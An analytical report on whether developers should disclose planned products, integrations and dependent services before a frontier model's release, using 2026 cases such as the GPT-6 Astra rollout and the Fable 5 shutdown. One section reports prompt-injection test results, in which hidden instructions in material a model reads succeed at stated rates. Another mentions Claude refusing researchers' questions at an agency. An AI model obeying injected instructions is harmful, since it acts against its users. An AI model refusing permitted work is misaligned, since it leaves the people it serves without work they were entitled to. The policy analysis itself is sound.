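# Disclosing planned products, integrations and dependent services before a frontier AI model is released

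## How a frontier model reaches the people who use it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most people use one through a product, such as a chat app, a coding assistant or a legal research service, which passes their words to the model and shows them the answer. Sometimes the model's developer also makes the product, but often another company, called a downstream developer, does. A model is released when people outside its developer can first use it, whether a chosen few or everyone. By then the developer usually knows some of the products the model will run in, and disclosure before release means telling someone else about them.

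GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example of how a frontier model reaches its users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on September 3, 2026. The company, its cloud partners and the technology press published notices as each way to access the model became available.

### Model, system and product

Strictly, a model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything around it when it runs, including standing instructions, tools it can call, filters that block some requests, and software that monitors for misuse. A product is a system that someone offers to users under a name and set terms.

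One model can be used in many systems that behave differently. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, the main tests of harmful requests cover the model without the system-level safeguards that OpenAI adds in live use. OpenAI also notes, in a footnote to its launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, that the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is slightly different in ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the version that other companies get. A model's test results are therefore only partial evidence about a product. According to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, subscribers who open the model menu in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation find Astra under the name GPT-6 Pro, so what users see on the screen is weak evidence of which model is running.

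### Distribution channels

A distribution channel is a route by which a model reaches users. Channels differ in how much of the final use the developer can see and in what the developer can still change after release.

Developers see more of how people use a model in their own apps than through any other channel. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tie each task to an account, and OpenAI modelled some of the tests in the system card on difficult conversations from live use. The company can also change nearly everything in these apps after release, including the model behind a menu entry, the instructions, the filters and the price. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk, and a monitor that can pause a task until the user has reviewed the next action.

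An application programming interface, or API, lets another company's software send requests to the model and get answers back. The model's developer sees the requests and the account that pays for them, but needs the other company's help to identify the person using that company's product. The June 23, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to its API, covers a dashboard of blocked requests, which relies on identifiers that product makers attach to their own end users. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-detection logs for only 30 days, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a third-party profile of the model, and eligible customers can get approval for no retention at all.

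OpenAI keeps control of the model it serves through the API and can change, reprice or withdraw it. On August 26, 2026, it shut down an older interface, the Assistants API. It has cruder control over the products customers build with the model. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue, but in the API the task stops and the product maker has to deal with the consequences.

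Cloud resellers add a company between the model's developer and the customer. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both sell access to Astra on their own platforms. AWS says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that runs the model, handles the workload, and that customers can use AWS controls to govern access and audit calls. Requests go to an Amazon address, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in AWS's Bedrock documentation. Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, likewise configure permissions, filters and monitoring themselves.

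Neither company explained in its announcement what OpenAI learns about these customers. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it monitors all tool-using activity in its external deployment of Astra for misaligned behaviour, but it is unclear from that statement whether the monitoring covers copies in another company's cloud. The channels also overlap, since AWS customers can set OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work (the part of ChatGPT meant for longer professional tasks) to use the model that Amazon serves on Bedrock.

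People who use a frontier model through another company's product may never have dealt with the model's developer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said in OpenAI's launch post that it was integrating Astra into Devin on launch day, and that the model had given the best results so far on Cognition's internal testing benchmark. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, described its own early testing. So OpenAI knew before release that at least one outside product would use the model from the first day, and it published this as an endorsement. Microsoft's announcement names Replit, whose customers build software with AI, as a company that gets Astra through Foundry, which puts both Microsoft and Replit between OpenAI and the user. OpenAI can change the model underneath such a product, but not the product's instructions, its interface or what its maker has promised to customers.

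Agents widen the problem because they act on other services. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools as it goes. An integration is a technical connection through which a product calls, contains or is controlled by a model. OpenAI opened a public beta of its Agents API on September 10. Downstream developers can connect it to their own tools and to servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. They can run the agent's working environment on OpenAI's machines or their own, and since October 30 they have also been able to replace the tools in an existing session. OpenAI can see the calls that pass through its service and can cut off the model, but it cannot undo what an outside tool does with a call.

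A developer could not list every such connection before release. Astra can operate ordinary software by reading the screen and clicking, and Microsoft advertises this ability for applications that have no dedicated API. An agent can therefore use a service whose owner never built an integration and may not know the agent is using it.

Developers have the least control over a model when its weights can be downloaded. Anyone who has the files can run, modify and embed the model on their own machines, and no requests come back to the developer. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, says in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that once the weights are out, the original developer is in effect unable to decommission the systems that others build with them. The developer can publish a better version or attach licence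 terms, but the old copies keep working. According to its launch post, OpenAI offers Astra only through its own services, Microsoft Azure and AWS, so downloadable weights played no part in the release.

### From internal use to general availability

Release usually comes in the middle of a longer process. The developer's staff use the model first, followed by a few outside testers. The company then stages access, giving the model to selected organisations before wider groups, and at some point declares general availability.

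In August, after tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, the company paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

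Outsiders' access depended on the type of work as well as the date. Fortune (2026) reported two days before the release that only a handful of partners, whom OpenAI called alpha testers, would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend these later through Daybreak, its programme for approved security defenders. The version for everyone else refuses tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw.

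The launch post gave the order of the channels and few dates. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), identified the first organisations to get access, and Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, and Digital Trends, in *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*, followed the rollout to subscribers. With the companies' own notices, they give this sequence:

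| Date in 2026 | Channel | Who gained access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme | A limited set of organisations | Axios |
| September 3 | OpenAI API | Downstream developers | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Microsoft Foundry | Customers in a limited access programme | Microsoft |
| September 4 | ChatGPT | Business customers and Pro subscribers, in a gradual rollout | Hall |
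| September 8 | Amazon Bedrock | AWS customers in general | AWS |
| Days after launch | ChatGPT Work and Codex | Plus subscribers, in a gradual rollout | Digital Trends |

A model can be generally available through one channel but not another. AWS declared Astra generally available on Bedrock on September 8, when free ChatGPT users had no access to it. OpenAI left the model off by default for companies with an Enterprise subscription, so an administrator had to enable it before staff could use it. The date of the API release is unclear, because OpenAI's changelog gives September 3, while the launch post of the same day promised API access "over the coming days".

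New products also arrived after the channels had opened. Twenty-six days after the release, on September 29, OpenAI added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The release-day card therefore lacked this appendix, whether or not OpenAI had already planned the product.

### Versions and aliases

A product specifies a model by sending its name with each request. Some names, known as snapshots, refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the model's developer can later point at a different version. With an alias, the product maker doesn't have to edit code whenever a better model comes out, but the product can change without its maker doing anything.

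Google Cloud's documentation describes auto-updated aliases for Gemini, Google's family of models, that move to a new stable version as soon as one is available. A product that calls one of these aliases therefore changes on release day. The documentation lists models from the older 2.0 and 2.5 generations. For a separate set of aliases ending in "-latest", Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* promised two weeks' notice by email before a change.

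OpenAI's nearest equivalent, `chat-latest`, follows the model that paying ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to the alias on August 6 and October 7 and none in between, so products that call it did not change when Astra was released and switched to a new version 34 days later. OpenAI recommends its named models for products in regular use, which should help many companies avoid such unexpected changes, but anyone can still build on the alias.

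A specific model name may not protect a product maker from changes in the model's behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists only `gpt-6-astra`, with no dated version. On September 25 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, handled images. The models' behaviour changed under the same names, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests. The fix was an improvement, but product makers who had worked around the fault still needed to know about it.

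Resellers also move customers to newer versions. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists automatic upgrades from the older GPT-4o for some Azure customers starting March 9, 2026, about three weeks before Microsoft retired those deployments. Providers can also limit who may use a model that is still in service. On September 18, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before and directed new projects to later models.

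Deliberately moving a product to Astra takes work. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells product makers to remove settings the model does not accept and to move any product that uses tools onto the newer Responses API. It also urges them to audit the instruction files the model can read, because Astra is more sensitive to these files than earlier models were and more likely to stop and ask a question. A company planning such a move for release day has to start beforehand, so somebody at the developer probably knows about it.

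OpenAI knew on September 3 about its own apps, its two cloud resellers and the companies that had tested the model for it. It might have learned of other planned uses by asking its API customers and resellers what they intended to switch over. It could not have known every tool that customers would later connect. Which planned uses should a developer disclose before release, and to whom? Should that information be able to change the release, or only help others prepare for it?

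## What it means to depend on a model

The planned uses a developer should disclose depend partly on what would happen if the model were withdrawn. Some companies would lose the product they sell. Others would switch to a competitor's model the same day, and many people would open a different app. A count of users or paying customers doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is a poor guide to the damage a withdrawal would do.

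### Use, integration and dependence

Using a model means sending it inputs and doing something with its outputs. A lawyer who asks a chat app to shorten an email is using a model, and if the app disappeared, she would shorten the email herself. If her firm's document system has a button that sends contracts to a model and displays summaries, the firm has an integration, even if no one presses the button.

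A dependent deployment is a product or service in use that would fail or get much worse if the model disappeared or changed. If a firm adds a button to its software that calls the model, and the button saves a few minutes a day, the firm has integrated the model but doesn't depend on it. If the firm has promised clients a review of every contract within a day, and has let go of the people who used to read them, its review service depends on the model. The code behind the button could be identical in both cases, so an engineer reading it could see that the firm uses the model but couldn't tell whether the firm depends on it.

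A service can also depend on a model without any integration. If paralegals paste contracts into a chat app all day to meet the deadline, the review service fails when the app does, and no software inventory would show the connection.

To judge whether a service would be "markedly worse" without the model, somebody must first set a standard. The firm might require the service to return every contract within a day and miss no more clauses than it did last year. It can then switch off the model in a test copy of the system and see whether the remaining staff and tools meet that standard. Without a standard, two honest people can disagree about whether the same product depends on the model.

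Changes belong in the definition because the model behind a name can change while the code that calls it keeps running, as with aliases. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google scheduled requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to go to newer models from December 1, 2026. A product that needs answers in a strict format or within half a second could then fail without receiving an error message.

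### Why customers and dependents differ

A developer's customer list includes some organisations that don't depend on its model, because they are only experimenting or have a second model ready. It also omits many that do depend on the model, because they pay someone other than the developer for it.

Direct dependents get the model from its developer, and indirect dependents get it through another company. In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to take its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, then suspended Fable 5 for everyone on its AI Gateway, through which product makers reach models from several developers. In a notice quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, Vercel said it did not know if or when access would return. Anthropic could see Vercel in its records, but probably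 not the product makers using the gateway or the businesses that relied on them.

Indirect dependence on a model can be as strong as direct dependence. If a model becomes unavailable, a clinic whose appointment system calls it through two intermediaries can lose as much as a company that calls it directly. The clinic will probably find out later, and it may not even know which model it has lost.

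Counting customers also hides differences between one company's uses of a model. A bank might run forty internal tools on one account, of which thirty-nine are conveniences and one screens payments for fraud. A list of dependents is therefore more useful if each entry describes a single deployment, including what it does and which organisation runs it.

### Reach, criticality and replacement time

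Reach is the number of organisations or people a model serves, directly and indirectly. By itself, it is weak evidence of dependence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been public for three days, so the number is more plausibly a count of people who could have opened the model than of people who had come to rely on it.

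Criticality is how much harm results if a dependent deployment fails. It can be high even when reach is low. The failure of a tool that helps a dozen operators run a water treatment plant does more harm than the failure of a caption generator with ten million users. Criticality also varies over time, since a tax preparation service does more harm if it fails in April than in August.

Replacement time is how long a dependent needs to move to another model and work acceptably again. Scheduled retirements are a good way to see the work involved. OpenAI announced on June 11, 2026, that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models in its API on December 11. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most code needs only a new model name. Some products also need changes to their settings or tool interface, as with a move to Astra. The recommended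 replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input, which could make a cheap high-volume service unprofitable even if the new model does the job well.

After connecting to the new model, the dependent still has to check that its answers are good enough, and in a hospital or a bank other people may have to approve the change. Customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning that they have trained OpenAI's model further on their own examples, have even more work, because the fine-tuned version stops working on the same day as the model it is based on. Replacement time therefore depends on the particular deployment, and for two companies that call the same model in the same way, it can be an hour for one and three months for the other.

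### Three hard cases

Dependence is most often hard to judge in products that switch between models. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026 and later renamed Grok Build, lets programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Its co-founder Michael Truell wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported this as 5% of the tool's customers, which is a different quantity. If each of 100 programmers sent one request in twenty to OpenAI, its share of traffic would be 5%, but all 100 would be using its models. The share could also be 5% if five programmers sent all their requests to OpenAI and the rest sent none, and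 those five might be in serious trouble without its models.

It helps to assess dependence separately for each function. A product that switches between models depends on one of them for a function if none of the others can perform that function to the required standard. If another can, the product depends on at least one of the capable models remaining available. This is a dynamic dependency, which software resolves while running, rather than a static one written into its code. The substitutes also have to be independent of each other. The June order covered both Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, so a product that switched between those two would have lost both at once.

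A model trained on another model's outputs is easier to classify, because it doesn't need the other model to run. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, his AI company, had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own, a process called distillation. If OpenAI shut down its models, xAI's trained models would keep working, so a chat app built on them is not a dependent deployment of OpenAI's models. The training process may be one, if xAI needs fresh outputs for its next version. The relation is still worth recording as part of the model's origin, because a model can pick up errors from the one whose outputs it learned from.

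A product can depend on a model without depending on the model's supplier if the product's developer has downloaded a copy. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made available for download. Composer 2 would keep working even if Moonshot stopped distributing Kimi.

A government can end the use of an open-weight model even if the developer can't. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, describes an investigation by two US House committees that proposed banning Chinese models from federal information systems and federal contract work. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. After a ban, the files would still run, but a contractor couldn't lawfully use them for that work. The time it needed to replace the model would matter just as much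 as if the developer had switched off a server. A record of dependence should therefore include who or what could interrupt the use.

### An invented platform with 200 clients

A hypothetical platform runs customer support for 200 businesses on one model. The platform is the model developer's only customer in this arrangement. Of the 200 clients, 150 use the model for simple replies and can switch to another model in 2 days. The other 50 have connected it to their order systems and need 30 days to test a substitute.

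Now suppose the developer withdraws the model without warning and every client starts switching at once. A client is back in business when it has finished switching or when the model returns, whichever happens sooner. The days it loses are therefore the smaller of the length of the withdrawal and its replacement time. In a 19-day withdrawal each fast client loses 2 days and each slow client loses 19:

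150 × 2 + 50 × 19 = 300 + 950 = 1,250 client-days

The slow clients make up a quarter of the total and bear 950 of the 1,250 client-days, or 76%. Their share depends on how long the withdrawal lasts:

| Length of withdrawal | Lost by the 150 fast clients | Lost by the 50 slow clients | Total client-days | Share borne by slow clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 300 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| 7 days | 300 | 350 | 650 | 54% |
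| 19 days | 300 | 950 | 1,250 | 76% |
| 30 days or more | 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 83% |

In a short outage, all clients suffer equally, so the number of clients is a fair measure of the harm. As the outage lengthens, nearly all the additional loss falls on businesses that can't switch to another model, so it becomes more useful to know which businesses those are than how many clients there are.

With 14 days' notice, the fast clients lose nothing, and the slow ones have 16 days of work left when the model disappears. The total loss falls from 1,250 client-days to 800. With 30 days' notice, it falls to zero if every client starts on the first day.

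Clients may not start rebuilding their products on the first day of a sudden withdrawal. It's reasonable to wait a little, because nobody knows whether or when the model will return. If all the clients wait a week, each fast client loses 9 days in the 19-day withdrawal instead of 2, and the total rises to 2,300. The slow clients lose no more than before, because they would have missed all 19 days anyway.

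The arithmetic counts every client-day equally, whether the client is a support desk for a pharmacy or one for a poster shop, so criticality needs a separate weight. The example also treats a client as either working or not working, when many would keep working with slower replies. It still shows which facts a planner needs, and the withdrawals of 2026 make it possible to check how many of those facts anyone had.

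### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an export-control order barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

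Anthropic suspended both models for all users, even though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Mondaq, Anthropic later updated its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality.

Published accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounded it to two weeks, while De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, counted 19 days. Counting only to June 30, when the government lifted the controls, gives 18 days. But users did not get Fable 5 back until July 1, when 9to5Mac posted at 3:30 p.m. that it was available globally again. For people who used Anthropic's own services, the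 outage lasted 19 days, almost to the hour.

Other groups waited for different periods. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26, two weeks after the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says that the July 1 restoration covered Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic promised customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds only that it would restore access as quickly as possible. Those who relied on these clouds for access were therefore cut off for longer than the headline figure.

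The service was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones, to stop the technique that had prompted the order. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer whose work on Fable 5 had gone smoothly in June might have found the service markedly worse in July, and if so, the disruption continued after July 1.

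Anthropic's other models stayed online and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which probably limited the damage. Companies that had just adopted it could often return to what they had used the week before, though this would have been harder for any that had already removed the old version or promised clients something only Fable 5 could do. If the order had come six months later, far more products would have been built around the model.

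There is little direct evidence of harm. devtake reports that the programmer Simon Willison logged a last successful request before the API began returning errors, and Vercel's notice shows that the shutdown reached at least one intermediary. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the order, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business. Mondaq gives no figure for the alleged loss.

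De Mooy, a policy consultant, wrote that every downstream customer felt the shutdown. That goes beyond the evidence, since a customer with a working fallback may hardly have noticed. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not publish how many products failed, how long their makers took to switch, or what it cost them. De Mooy's broader point, that the government can now switch off a supplier to hospitals, universities and banks without warning, seems right, since Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice and its customers had less.

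### The supply-chain-risk designation

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had already caused a different kind of withdrawal in the spring, when one group of organisations had to stop using Claude for one kind of work even though the model kept running.

The dispute began over contract terms that would let the department use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, 2026, four days after he had announced it publicly. The government used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

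A federal court in California ruled in August that Anthropic's designation under a defence procurement statute was invalid and amounted to retaliation for the company's public statements. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. On November 18 the government asked the full court not to rehear that case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The surviving designation is enough on its own to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

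Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the exclusion covers subcontracts as well as prime contracts. In March the advice to contractors was fairly general. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, told them to start by reviewing their contracts for supply-chain-risk clauses. National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described a six-month phase-out of Claude and urged contractors to assess their use of the technology and prepare contingency plans.

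By July the requests had become specific. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes agencies and prime contractors asking companies to identify and remove Anthropic's products and services, and to certify that they no longer used them. The wording of the requests differed materially between agencies, and even between offices of the same agency.

Before signing such a certificate, a contractor has to check more than its invoices from Anthropic. Its programmers may choose Claude inside Cursor, its staff may use a document service that calls Claude through Amazon, and a subcontractor may have used Claude to write part of the software it delivers. In each case the contractor has to ask another company, which may have to ask its own suppliers. Differences in wording between certificates add to the work. If one office asks about its own contract and another asks about the whole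 business, a contractor that relies on the inventory it made for the first could sign a false certificate for the second.

This kind of tracing also covers more than dependence. The certificates concern any use of Claude, so a contractor has to report an engineer's occasional question as well as a planning system that would fail without the model. A company could complete the tracing and still not know which of its services depend on Claude.

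The department did raise criticality in court, arguing that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. Steptoe reports that the judges found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited. The judges also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it. Depending on a company that could change the model was thus enough to count as a risk, without proof that the company meant harm.

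Much less is known about how removing Claude affected the contractors. Law firms have warned of contract violations and disrupted services, but these are predictions about legal risk. There appear to be no public figures on how many contractors found Claude in their systems, how many deployments they replaced, or how long that took. The government chose the six-month phase-out period, so its length doesn't show how long replacement took.

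### The Cursor cut-off

Dependents had time to prepare in OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX, which they had lacked in June. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to the tool and proposed November 12 as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI argued that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given earlier violations by Musk's companies. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

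The notice ran for 76 days, the maximum under the contract. In the invented example, all 200 clients could have switched in that time with weeks to spare. Cursor's users also had three alternatives, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026): they could enter their own OpenAI API key, install OpenAI's Codex extension inside the editor, or choose a different model. Engadget quotes an Anthropic co-founder promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which matters because a substitute is useful only if its supplier can handle the extra demand.

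A user's own key would work for chat and for the agent that edits code, but not for autocomplete, background agents, scheduled automations or Cursor's command-line tool. A programmer who sometimes asked an OpenAI model for advice could have carried on almost unchanged, but a team that had used one to automate its overnight code checks would have had to rebuild them or accept another model's results. The 5% traffic figure does not measure how many such teams there were.

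The cut-off never took effect. When the November 12 deadline came, OpenAI extended access without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on November 30, and on December 2 the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in it. A Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), adds that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published those protections or the price. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

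One part of the August notice took effect much earlier. OpenAI had said it would not provide future models to Cursor, and it released Astra six days later. If it kept to that position until the new agreement, Cursor went 90 days without supplying Astra under its own contract, while competing tools such as Devin had the model from launch day. The definition of dependence does not capture this loss, because nothing in Cursor stopped working. A product can fall behind its competitors when its maker can't get a new model, even if every model it already uses remains available.

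There was no outage, so no client-days were lost. Any burden fell on people who prepared for a cut-off that did not come, by moving to another editor, paying for their own API access or retesting their work on a different model. For 96 days, from the notice to the new agreement, users had to decide whether to prepare without knowing how the dispute would end. Neither OpenAI nor SpaceX has published how many did.

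## The argument for disclosure before release and the objections to it

Cursor's users lacked information that OpenAI and SpaceX had, and a similar gap exists before every frontier release. The argument for closing it, by telling someone outside the developer about planned uses, has four premises:

1. A model's risk depends partly on where people use it.
2. The developer knows of planned uses that others don't.
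3. Knowing about those uses before release can change a decision about testing, safeguards or timing.
4. The same correction costs more once others depend on the model.

If all four are true, someone outside the company should be told about at least some planned uses before release. There is good evidence that how a model is used affects its risk and that developers know things others don't, but much less evidence on whether anyone would act on the information.

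### How much the setting matters

Engineers have long judged a system's safety in the place where it will operate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that, for a self-driving car, this means considering the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on frontier models usually looks at questions that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that few safety questions can be answered by examining the model alone.

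Tests of prompt injection show how much the risk can depend on where a model is used. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A bank that used this model to write code would have taken a very different risk from one that let it operate a payment system through a graphical interface.

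An ordinary chat product can also behave differently from the bare model. Anthropic found that the newer Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, where it has standing safety instructions, than through the API without them. A developer who adds no such instructions therefore gets less protection than the app's results suggest.

These gaps may shrink as models improve. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the preceding model. If a model resists attack equally well everywhere, a list of its planned uses reveals less about its risk.

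A second reason for doubt comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested models inside scaffolds, the software that breaks a task into pieces and calls the model on each. A scaffold can change a model's score more on one safety benchmark than on another, but these differences explained only 1.5% of the variation in results. The choice of model explained only slightly more, 1.9%. The paper recommends publishing each safety score with a "number needed to harm" for the expected kind of deployment. This measure, borrowed from medicine, gives the number of uses per additional failure.

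The Opus 5 result also doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, 129 failed attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic ran the tests in its own software, and another company's browser agent may not have the same protections.

More importantly, the damage from a failure depends on the use even when the failure rate doesn't, as with the caption generator and the water treatment plant. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the sensible middle position that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the setting. To put the second kind in place, somebody has to know what the product and the setting will be.

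### What a developer can know in advance

OpenAI knew before Astra's release that Cognition was building it into Devin, but an outsider had little chance of finding out. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships between AI organisations, and they acknowledge that such documents omit private deals. An integration that companies plan to announce on launch day is a private deal until then.

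Even so, developers can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose model, especially those that come through agents, cloud resellers or downloaded weights. A list drawn up before release would also be skewed toward the large commercial partners that tested the model early. It would probably miss, for example, a water company that was going to get the model through two intermediaries.

A disclosure duty can allow for this by covering only what the developer knows. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it describe how they expect people to use a model and explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how it will fit into other systems. The code treats information about future business as subject to change, so a company that drops a product hasn't necessarily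 misreported its plans.

A partial list can still be useful, because a single entry may cover many people. In the invented example, one entry for the support platform would have covered 200 businesses. But hospitals may use the model even if none appear on the list.

If a company must report only what it already knows, it can reduce what it must report by not asking its customers. The code has this weakness. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires developers to keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Requiring developers to ask their largest customers and resellers would close much of the gap, but would take more work.

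It is hard to estimate how much extra work disclosure would require. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, replies to worries about burden that companies already hold the information he wants them to share. But he is discussing training runs, for which a company must know the dates, the location and the computing power. Knowledge of downstream use is more scattered. A salesperson may know that a hospital group has signed a contract, an engineer may know which functions the group has tested, and only the hospital may know whether it has a fallback.

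### Whether disclosure would change a decision

Some decisions before release do depend on where a model will be used. Under the European code, a developer chooses safeguards that suit its release and distribution strategy, such as limiting access to vetted customers at first or keeping the weights private. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. A company that expects only programmers to use a model might reasonably choose different safeguards from one that has agreed to put it in a benefits office.

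Disclosing planned uses can also reveal gaps in testing. VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection tests that developers had published by spring 2026. Anthropic reported tests for four kinds of use, including browsers and computer control. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to other services, and Google had published no tests. A regulator who learned that a partner was about to put GPT-5.5 in a browser agent would have had a reason to ask OpenAI for a browser test.

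But the developer already knows its own plans and can run that test without telling anybody. Disclosure adds something only if the recipient acts on it, or if the developer takes more care because someone is watching. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists inaccurate reports and recipients who lack the capacity to respond among the main obstacles to the reporting scheme it proposes. The people who led the drafting of the European code had similar worries about the EU's AI Office, which receives the reports. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, they called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of tracking developments in frontier AI.

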